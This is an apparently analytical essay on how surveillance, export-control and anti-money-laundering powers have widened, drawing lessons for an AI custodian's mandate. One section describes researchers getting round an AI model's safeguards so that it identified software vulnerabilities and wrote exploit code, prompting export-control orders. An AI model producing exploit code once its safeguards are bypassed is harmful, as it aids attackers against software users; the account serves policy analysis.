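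Those low counts may omit some searches. Starks (2026), in *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law*, reported that a surveillance court judge objected to tools the government uses to process messages. One filter reportedly let analysts retrieve information in a way that should have counted as a search for an American. Two senators and a coalition of civil liberties groups said the law required officials to release the judge's opinion by 13 September, but it was still secret in late October. Until it is released, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent decline comes from fewer searches and how much from searches the FBI didn't count.

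### New providers and new purposes in 2024

The same 2024 law that restricted searches also widened the programme. The government had tried to make a company, reportedly a data centre, help with Section 702 collection. The surveillance court ruled in 2022 that the company did not fit the statute's definition of a communications provider, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The government then asked Congress to change the definition. The new definition also covers any service provider with "access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, or could, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Supporters said the change would close a technical gap. Critics feared that it could reach the owner of an office building or a company that repairs office routers.

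The law also expanded the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths, after an amendment by Representative Dan Crenshaw of Texas. Agencies could already collect messages about some drug traffickers by connecting those traffickers to foreign governments or terrorism, but the new wording let them ask the court for a certification on drugs alone. Another change allowed officials to search the data when vetting foreigners who want to enter the United States.

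The court rejected the first drug certification in February 2025 because the CIA's and NSA's procedures did not clearly include the stricter test for information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April. This was a modest check on an expansion Congress had already chosen, but it made the agencies correct their rules before they began collecting data under the certification. ODNI reports that only the CIA and the NSA may acquire data under it, so the FBI has no direct access to that data.

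The new law's best-known restriction affected few searches. It stopped the FBI from searching for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, except in emergencies or to meet duties in court cases. In the year to November 2022, FBI staff had sought to open the results of only 16 such searches. The new law would still allow 14 of them, because they were for criminal cases in which prosecutors had to find and preserve evidence or disclose it to the defence. A general warrant requirement would have affected far more searches, but a House amendment to add one failed in a 212 to 212 tie.

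### A lapse that did not stop collection

Congress had extended Section 702 for only two years, so it had to decide again in April 2026. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes a late-night standoff that ended with a ten-day extension. Legislators from both parties were holding out for a warrant rule. The House then passed a three-year renewal, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* (Bullis, 2026) reports that seven Republican senators voted to block debate on a bipartisan deal.

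Besides privacy, the dispute concerned Bill Pulte, whom Trump had chosen to oversee the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democrats opposed extending Section 702 while he held the post, CBS News reported in *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. On 11 June, 19 House Republicans and nearly all House Democrats voted down another short extension, and the authority lapsed the next day. Trump then announced that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill.

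Collection continued anyway, because the court had approved a year's certifications in March and the law lets collection run until they expire. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, calculates that the government can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, though Roll Call notes that nobody has tested this in court. Republican leaders had warned that about 65 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on the authority. By mid-July, with collection still running, Congress had moved on to other matters.

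In November intelligence officials asked Congress to restore Section 702, and some legislators hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress met. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, argued that the new Democratic majority would probably reform the programme, which gave supporters of the existing version a reason to hurry. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, named the senior Democrats Jim Himes and Mark Warner among those pressing for renewal. A coalition urged leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

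The lapse shows that renewal was not automatic, although critics of sunset clauses often assume it is. But the grace period weakened the deadline. Collection could continue for a year afterward, so neither side had much reason to compromise. If collection had stopped on 12 June, both the campaigners for warrants and the officials warning that people might die would have had more leverage.

### How bulk telephone collection ended

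The NSA's collection of telephone records started in the same emergency but ended differently. From 2001 the agency collected the numbers, times and lengths of most Americans' calls in bulk, but not the conversations. It relied at first on Bush's orders. In 2006 the government moved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The surveillance court accepted that everyone's call records could be relevant, because the NSA might need them to find one terrorist's contacts. This interpretation greatly widened what the government could collect, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order in June 2013.

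The disclosures opened a secret interpretation to public dispute. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised bulk collection. Section 215 lapsed at the start of June, and a day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the telephone companies and allowed the NSA to request only those connected to a specific term, such as a phone number. Bulk collection under Section 215 stopped that November.

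The replacement was still large, with the NSA receiving more than 500 million call records in 2017, but it had technical faults and little value. The NSA deleted the records it had received, stopped using the system and let the legal authority expire in 2020. The government can still get some business records under an older, narrower provision, and the number of phone numbers and other identifiers in the material it collected rose from 63,260 in 2024 to 268,369 in 2025. Even so, nobody has restored the old telephone database.

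This programme was easier to end than Section 702 because it affected nearly every American with a telephone, an appeals court had rejected its legal basis, and its defenders had few successes to point to. Companies also kept the records for billing, so Congress could remove the government's copy without losing the data altogether. Section 702 is much more useful to the government, but mainly for watching foreigners. Its usefulness is therefore weaker evidence that the FBI needs to search for Americans without a warrant.

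Officials have also given up one kind of collection under Section 702. The NSA used to collect some messages that mentioned a target, even if the target had neither sent nor received them. It stopped in 2017 after repeatedly failing to follow the court's rules for handling them, and Congress banned the practice in 2024. Masnick and Cushing, otherwise harsh critics of the programme, welcome the end of the practice in *backdoor searches*. As with the telephone records, the change kept the data out of the store.

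### Wording, stored data and who asked

| Change | What made it possible | Who pressed for it | What reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action, 1947–48 | A loose clause and secret funds | State and defence officials | Nothing, though later laws added approvals and reports |
| Mail opening, 1953 | Access to the post, despite the law | CIA staff | A postal inspector's refusal |
| CHAOS, 1967 | Existing files and foreign contacts, despite the ban | Two presidents, with the CIA director's help | A later CIA director |
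| Bulk telephone records, 2001 | Presidential orders, then a broad reading of "relevant" | The White House and the NSA | Exposure, a court ruling and a new statute |
| FBI searches for Americans | A store of messages and a software default | FBI agents, case by case | New software and approvals, later written into law |
| More providers and purposes, 2024 | New statutory wording | The government and members of Congress | Nothing so far |

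Broad wording alone started none of these changes. In each case someone first wanted a task done, and the wording determined whose permission they needed. In 1948 that permission came from a committee of the president's officials meeting in secret. In 2022 judges refused to broaden the narrower definition of a provider, so the government had to win a vote in Congress. It got the wider power, but opponents knew what was being proposed and forced a public debate. This is a good reason to leave an "other functions" clause out of an AI custodian's mandate, though leaving it out doesn't guarantee that the mandate will stay narrow.

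Stored data widened the FBI's work in a less visible way. Thousands of agents each searched a database that might help with their own cases, and the total reached three million searches without any single decision that a legislator could have opposed. This fits Downs's account, in which small choices add up inside a bureau, better than Niskanen's, in which a chief seeks a larger budget. It also means that the staff's motives could be respectable.

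Existing capability did not make widespread use inevitable, however. The FBI's searches fell while the store grew, and a default setting accounted for much of the drop. Controls on use can therefore be easy to introduce and effective, but someone has to keep counting the searches, and the argument over the filter shows how much the count depends on the definition of a search. A rule that keeps an agency from holding the data is harder to evade. Once the NSA lost the bulk telephone records, it could not use them for any purpose, including those no legislator had thought of.

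The cases may make American agencies look worse than they are, since they come from programmes that leaks and investigations exposed. They may also leave out abuses that nobody has discovered. But the mail opening is evidence that drafting alone does not keep an agency's work narrow, because the law was clear and the staff knew it. The programme ended when someone outside the CIA, who controlled access to the letters, would no longer provide it. An AI custodian that needed another body's cooperation to reach models or test data would face a similar check if that body could refuse and would learn what the custodian was doing with them.

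## Export controls: whether stopping evasion requires an open-ended clause

Congress could have left "other functions and duties" out of the CIA's charter and still had a working intelligence agency. An open-ended clause is harder to leave out of export controls, because the buyers they target can read the rules. If the rules only list goods, buyers for a weapons programme will look for useful goods that aren't listed. Governments have responded with catch-all clauses, which require a licence for any item, listed or not, that would go to a prohibited use or user. The first American catch-all concerned nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a later one to cut off access to two AI models.

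### How a catch-all works

Suppose a government requires an export licence for pumps that move more than 100 litres a minute, because a weapons plant needs that much. The plant can buy two that move 60 each. Officials could lower the threshold to 50, but then dairies and breweries would need licences too, and the plant could still buy three pumps that move 45 each. A catch-all clause instead requires a licence for a pump of any size if the exporter knows that the buyer makes weapons, so dairies and breweries can still buy pumps below the original threshold without one.

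An American catch-all can apply if the exporter knows about the forbidden use, or if the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, tells the exporter about it (Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, *EAR Part 744*, a bureau guide). Having good reason to suspect the use counts as knowledge. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson 2000), a speech by a Commerce official, gives the example of a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. An exporter who ignores such a warning sign can break the law even if the computer is on no list. Nilsson said that over 95 per cent of American exports were on no list, so the clause covers far more trade than the list does.

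Exporters complained that they couldn't know which buyers worried the government. According to Nilsson, officials responded by setting up a process for telling them. Officials use an is-informed letter to notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of sale, regardless of what it knows. The government also gives notice publicly through the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people. Anyone who wants to supply them with the goods specified in their entry has to apply for a licence first.

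A catch-all clause can leave open which items it covers, which purposes it covers, or both. A clause covering "anything for use in a nuclear weapon" leaves the items open but fixes the purpose, while one covering "anything contrary to our interests" leaves both open. Evasion is mainly a reason to leave the items open, since buyers get round a list by substituting items that aren't on it.

### Widening the forbidden ends

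American export control law has long had broad purposes. In 1949 Congress let the president restrict exports to protect the domestic economy, further foreign policy or guard national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The catch-alls started with much narrower purposes, so they are a better test of whether a limit holds.

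The United States added its nuclear catch-all in the early 1980s and the next one because of Iraq. On 1 July 1990 the United States and its allies dropped controls on thirty categories of equipment, including a type of furnace that Iraq had ordered and could have used to make parts for atomic bombs and missiles. *Testimony*, by the Wisconsin Project, which tracks the spread of such weapons, describes how the White House stopped the shipment after the manufacturer had crated the furnaces.

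That December the White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. It put worldwide controls on 50 chemicals, extended the nuclear catch-all to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons, and introduced penalties for Americans who knowingly helped such programmes. When the rules came out in March 1991, just after the Gulf War, the White House (1991) justified them by citing Saddam Hussein's use of chemical weapons and Scud missiles.

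Officials also wanted a catch-all because they were shortening the list. As the Cold War ended, the government lifted controls on much ordinary trade, and Nilsson reports that the number of licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. A clause aimed at dangerous buyers made it safer to stop checking harmless ones. People who worry about mission creep tend to overlook that an open-ended clause can come with less control overall.

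But evasion explains only part of what Iraq obtained. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, an analysis of Commerce Department records, found that the department licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990. Iraq didn't need a gap in the list to get those goods, because officials read the applications and approved them. Better judgement in applying the existing list would have stopped much of this trade without any new clause.

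The Commerce Department first published the Entity List in 1997 to name buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008) extended it to anyone whose activities are, or might become, contrary to the "national security or foreign policy interests" of the United States. The rule gives five examples, such as supporting terrorists or obstructing an inspection, but the list is not exhaustive, and the conduct need not involve American goods.

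The bureau said it wanted to be precise, restricting one troublesome buyer without burdening a whole country or class of goods. Three of the companies and groups that commented agreed with the idea, but another called the proposal seriously flawed and imprecise. The bureau answered that the proposal was precise enough, though it explained in more detail how a committee of several departments would decide. A listed company can ask the committee to remove it but can't appeal the answer within the department.

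The final rule also dropped a phrase about human rights from one of the examples to make the example clearer. The deletion had little effect on what the list could cover. By 2021, the Congressional Research Service was describing export controls as one of the first Trump administration's tools against human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Using the list this way may have been right, and it required no change to the wording, because the purpose fits easily within "foreign policy interests".

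The controls also expanded to cover military uses over the same period. A 2007 rule required licences for certain goods that would support China's armed forces, and was meant to leave civilian trade alone. Separating military from civilian trade became harder as American officials grew worried about China's policy of using commercial technology for military advantage. In 2018 Congress extended the controls on what Americans may do abroad to cover work for foreign military intelligence services, and in 2021 the bureau added a catch-all for military-intelligence uses, section 744.22 of its regulations. Tongele and colleagues explain that the older military rule covers only specified goods for China, while section 744.22 covers every item under the bureau's authority. It applies to military intelligence bodies from ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

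The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date. Earlier laws did, but when the last of them expired in 2001, presidents kept the controls in place for seventeen years by declaring a national emergency and using emergency powers. The deadline that Congress dropped in 2018 had therefore already failed to end the controls.

### Chips and the letters of 2022

In August 2022 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, received an is-informed letter requiring it to get a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, because of the risk that their armed forces would use them. Its rival AMD received a similar letter. Six weeks later the bureau published general rules on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that broader public restrictions commonly follow such private letters.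 Used this way, a letter is a temporary measure while officials draft public rules.

The chip rules also produced an unusually clear case of buyers and sellers working around a list. The October 2022 thresholds covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but was legal to export because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In October 2023 the bureau closed this gap without an open-ended clause, by amending the thresholds on its published list to cover the A800, but Chinese companies had about a year to stock up first.

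### The European version

The European Union faces the same buyers. Its 2021 dual-use regulation, which governs goods with both civilian and military uses, splits the open-ended powers across Articles 4 to 10.

| Article | What it covers | What triggers control |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any unlisted dual-use item | Possible use in weapons of mass destruction or their missiles, military use in a country under an arms embargo, or use in arms exported without permission |
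| 5 | Unlisted surveillance technology | Possible use in internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law |
| 6 | Brokering of listed items | An Article 4 use |
| 7 | Listed items passing through the EU | An Article 4 use |
| 8 | Technical help with listed items | An Article 4 use |
| 9 | Unlisted items that one member state decides to control | Public security, including terrorism, or human rights |
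| 10 | Unlisted items on another member state's published list | A notice that the item may serve a use of concern for public security or human rights |

Article 4 works much like the American clause. National authorities can tell an exporter that it needs a licence, and an exporter who knows of a forbidden use must report it and wait for a decision. Europe has also added to its list of forbidden uses. The first version, in 1994, covered weapons of mass destruction. A 2000 regulation added military uses in embargoed countries, and the 2021 one added surveillance technology, after European companies had sold such tools to repressive governments. But each addition required new legislation whose text governments had to agree on, whereas in the United States the bureau made the comparable change in 2008 by itself.

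Article 9 is the open-ended part, because "public security" could cover a great deal and a member state can act on it alone. The state must notify the European Commission, which publishes the measure. The Netherlands used Article 9 in 2023 to restrict some of the chipmaking machines of ASML, a Dutch company. A European government that wanted to keep all foreigners away from an AI model would probably have to use it too, because Article 4 lists no end use broad enough. This design makes controls slower and less consistent, since 27 national authorities can reach different views about the same buyer.

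### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners who defend computer systems could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

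At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter cited section 744.22 and a provision of the 2018 Act, 50 U.S.C. §4817, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

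The letter gave no details of the danger. The fullest public account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose statements Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks called the flaw serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports a different account from a source close to the company, who claimed that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a security threat.

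Anthropic also disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, older models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep the technique from attackers, because the models Anthropic named were already in wide use.

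On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable in place. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, while Mythos remained limited to approved organisations. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the 18-day standoff to a single new safety filter. Anthropic reported that the filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Government testers reviewed the filter before the controls were lifted.

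Both sides could cite the outcome as support. One filter could fix the flaw, which suggests that the flaw was narrow, as Anthropic had said. But the company built the filter within three weeks of losing its best product, so a supporter of the order could say that the pressure worked.

The settlement went well beyond the flaw. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic committed to giving officials earlier access to powerful new models, sharing information about misuse, and providing staff and computing power for government testing. Some of this continued work already under way, and Anthropic presented the rest as its own proposals. Still, it made these promises at the end of a dispute in which Commerce could keep its main product off the market, and none of them has much to do with foreign military intelligence.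 On the day of the second letter, another AI developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it had received no public order to do so.

### Is access an export?

The order's legal basis looked weak. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence bodies from ten countries, but the order covered every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for concern, but knows of no precedent for basing such a broad worldwide requirement on that concern.

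The other weakness was the word "export". American law treats handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This "deemed export" requires a "release" of the technology. A Fable user sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on those computers. The bureau had itself said, in published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule it added that potential access to technology doesn't by itself count as a release.

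Commerce could reply that a model differs from ordinary software because of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own system on the answers. Enough access might then amount to taking the technology. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code before running it. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source from object code, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If that risk doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation would make access to a model one. The comparison is good, though it would weaken if distillation became much cheaper and more accurate than reverse engineering.

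Rozenshtein raises a theory that avoids this problem. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology, and the user plainly receives it. That theory would support a ban on dangerous answers, but the letter named whole models. To justify cutting off all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, which was in dispute. A control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend, but it would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign staff, including people who might have helped fix the flaw.

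In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked that power. The bill is some evidence of this, but one chamber's vote in 2026 can't settle the meaning of a 2018 law, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about existing law.

No court has answered the question either. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. The controls ended a week later, and Legion dropped the suit. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who warned that every company building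 on American AI still faces the same threat. Because the order ended before any judge examined it, the next secretary can still use the government's reading of the law. A company in Anthropic's position will nearly always prefer a quick settlement to a long case, so this could easily happen again.

### Rules withdrawn

The controls have also shrunk. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with terms that varied by country group, and it put the weights of some AI models on the control list for the first time. Industry and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it thought would have stifled American innovation. The formal repeal came only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim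 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the repeal also removed the list entry for model weights. This left Commerce with no published category for advanced AI models, five months after it had restricted two of them by letter.

Another retreat concerned a rule against evasion. A company on the Entity List could often buy what it wanted through a subsidiary with a different name. In late September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security automatically extended the restrictions to any business at least half owned by listed companies. The bureau adds their stakes together, so a factory owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another is covered (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

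The rule lasted about six weeks. The bureau suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal, as Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) report in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. In return, China promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium and other materials to American users, according to the National Law Review. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the pause to 10 January 2027. Beijing extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American organisations by two months, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) linked to the latest round of trade talks.

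If evasion by subsidiaries was dangerous enough to justify the rule, it presumably remained dangerous after the deal. The suspension therefore suggests that leaders value export controls partly for bargaining. Bargaining is an additional purpose for a security power, and it can lead leaders to narrow the controls as well as widen them.

### Remote use of chips, and China's own list

Chinese companies that can't import advanced chips can rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this route. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of a measure that combines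 a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after it has bought the chips. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. Separately, it requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters do not need these licences if they report their shipments.

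The bureau called the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, and its argument is good. A ban on selling a chip to a Chinese company achieves little if the company can use the same chip over the internet. The rule also has a stronger legal basis than the June letter, because the licence requirement applies when somebody ships or transfers a physical chip. Its text is published and states a threshold, although it took effect on publication, before the public could comment.

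The initiative for the rule came from outside the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency trying to expand its authority would be unlikely to publicize that others had written its rule. Political leaders also started most of the other steps, from the White House in 1990 to a cabinet secretary's letter in 2026. This fits Wilson's picture of agencies reluctant to expand better than Niskanen's picture of agencies that seek to.

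In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls as a list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 14 additions to the prohibited exports and 26 to the restricted ones. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large AI models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through a programming interface, the kind of remote use that Commerce treated as an export in June.

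Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI and 12 concern solar power. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that officials were worried about national security and "misuse and abuse" of technology. Those worries are plausible for an AI agent but less so for a solar panel, where protecting China's industrial lead seems a likelier motive. A list can therefore widen for reasons unrelated to danger, even without a catch-all clause. But a list does let anyone see the solar entries and question them.

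### How much of the widening did evasion require?

Evasion is a strong reason to keep the range of controlled items open-ended. No list can name everything useful to a weapons programme, and the furnaces and the A800 show how quickly a gap can matter. Evasion is also a reason for rules on subsidiaries and rented chips, which close ways round an existing restriction.

The need to stop evasion does much less to explain why the forbidden ends grew from nuclear weapons to "foreign policy interests". Selling to the Chinese army is a different danger from evading a rule about nuclear bombs, and somebody had to decide that it mattered. That decision may well have been right, but the European regulation shows that it didn't have to come from the bureau. Most of the widening that changed the purpose of these controls was therefore a choice.

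The June order is a mixed case. Its defenders could argue that it had to cover all foreigners, because a ban limited to ten countries' military intelligence services would have been useless when an agent can sign up from anywhere with a false address. But the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposed the order, observes that location is easy to disguise and that nothing stopped an American from passing a model's answers to a foreigner. The surest way to enforce the ban was to shut out Americans too, and Anthropic did. Each step follows from the one before, and together they turn a rule about foreign spies into one that affects every user. The same reasoning could widen any control on access to a general-purpose AI model.

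Nobody has produced evidence, though, that foreign spies were using Fable. Officials were alarmed by a flaw that one American company had found in another's safeguards, and the natural remedy would have been a product recall. The government had no power to recall AI models, because its recent order covered only voluntary testing. But it could send an export-control letter on a Friday afternoon without publishing it, consulting anyone or persuading a judge. That, more than evasion, is probably why the flaw became a question of export law. Without this power, officials who believed Sacks's version would have looked for another, but a slower or more public one would have required them to explain the danger first.

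A custodian would need some freedom to decide which items it controls, since developers could otherwise design a model to fall just outside its definitions, as Nvidia did with its chips. Its founding law could grant that freedom but list the dangers the custodian may act on, so that adding one would take a legislative vote. Rasser's rule that emergency orders lapse without written findings wouldn't have helped Legion, whose case ended because the government lifted the order. The law would therefore also have to let a judge rule on an emergency order after the custodian had withdrawn it.

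## Anti-money-laundering rules: whether each added crime makes the next easier to add

Export controls make companies check certain buyers, while anti-money-laundering rules make banks monitor all their customers and report suspicious ones to the state. The international rules began in 1989 as a way to find drug money. Governments have since extended them to cover terrorism, weapons programmes and tax evasion, mostly by open agreement.

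### How banks report on their customers

Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from. A drug dealer with a suitcase of banknotes wants the money to look like a restaurant's takings, and usually needs a bank to accept it at some point. Banks have to establish who each customer is and, if the customer is a company, who owns it. American banks must also report anyone who pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. They must report transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve crime or that have no apparent lawful purpose, and they are not allowed to tell the customer about these reports of suspicious activity.

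Each country has a financial intelligence unit that collects such reports. The American one is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in the year to September 2025. Some 464 federal, state and local agencies can use its search tool. Officials ran more than 63.9 million searches that year, nearly all through federal systems with their own link to the data.

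A predicate crime is an offence whose proceeds the law treats as dirty money. Suppose illegal logging is not on a country's list of predicate crimes. Prosecutors can charge the loggers, but a banker who knowingly moves their profits isn't laundering money. Legislators can add logging to the list without anyone having to build a new database or train a new inspectorate. Once they do, the banker commits a crime too, and every bank has to look out for such payments.

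### From drug money to virtual assets

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering. The G7 leaders created it at their Paris summit in July 1989. Its thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), cites a UN estimate that the drug trade earned $300 billion in 1987. Once that money crossed a border, the authorities usually lost track of it. FATF began with sixteen members and agreed on forty recommendations within a year. The recommendations aren't binding, but FATF evaluates countries against them and publicly lists those that fall short, which can make foreign banks reluctant to deal with those countries.

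| Year | What FATF added | What prompted it | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | Drug money (the original task) | The cocaine and heroin trade | G7 leaders |
| 1996 | Serious crime in general | New laundering methods, and the difficulty of tying money to drugs | Member governments |
| 2001 | Terrorist finance | The attacks of 11 September | The United States and other G7 governments |
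| 2012 | Proliferation finance, meaning money for weapons of mass destruction | Iran's and North Korea's weapons programmes | The UN Security Council, and FATF's own researchers |
| 2012 | Tax crimes | Lost revenue after the 2008 financial crisis | Probably G20 governments, then campaigning against tax havens |
| 2018–19 | Virtual assets such as bitcoin | Ransomware and drug sales paid for in cryptocurrency | G20 finance ministers and FATF's American president |

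By 1993 nearly all FATF members had outlawed the laundering of drug money or were about to. But prosecutors had to show that the money came from drugs, not just from crime, and a launderer could claim to have thought it came from smuggled cigarettes. In 1996 FATF removed that defence by extending its rules to serious crime in general. It also made suspicious activity reports compulsory that year, when 19 of its members had already required them by 1994. With both changes, FATF was partly catching up with what governments had done at home.

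The addition of terrorist finance in 2001 changed the character of the system more than any other. Rules about where money came from now also had to cover where it was going, and the money may be somebody's wages or a gift to a charity. The sums are also small. According to FATF's history, the September attacks cost $500,000 to plan, an amount that is hard for a bank to spot among ordinary payments. According to the same history, FATF got the job because of its success against money laundering, which fits the earlier argument that leaders in a hurry choose an existing agency.

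FATF also became a powerful way to change other countries' laws. In 2015 it examined the terrorist-finance laws of nearly 200 jurisdictions, and 96 of them then passed new legislation. Most of these jurisdictions had no vote in FATF, which in 2019 had 38 members and a wider network of 205 jurisdictions. Parliaments did vote on the resulting laws, but many did so under threat of a bad rating.

The 2012 rules on proliferation best support the idea that one addition leads to another. When the same set of rules covers two dangers, a weaker rule for one of them starts to look like a gap. The proliferation rules began narrowly, with a duty to freeze the assets of people and companies named by the Security Council. By 2019 FATF was pointing out that several of its measures against terrorist finance did "not yet fully apply" to proliferation, and in 2020 it began requiring countries and banks to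 assess the risk of proliferation finance.

The timing doesn't show that additions got steadily easier, though. The intervals between new kinds of crime were seven, five and eleven years, and the next large change, in 2018, covered a way of paying rather than a crime. Each step also had its own cause. It's hard to believe governments would have ignored terrorist finance after September 2001 even if FATF had never moved beyond drugs.

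### How a temporary body became permanent

The G7 set up FATF as a temporary forum, and for thirty years its members had to keep renewing it. BFSB's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004) reports that in 2004 they extended it for eight years, the longest term until then. One of their reasons was that its remit had widened in 2001 to cover terrorist finance. In 2012 they extended it for another eight years.

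A speaker then argued to FATF's ministers that FATF had "evolved from a temporary forum" and that its mandate should become open-ended. The ministers agreed in April 2019, more than a year and a half before the existing mandate expired. FATF (2019) explained that the threats it dealt with were "enduring concerns".

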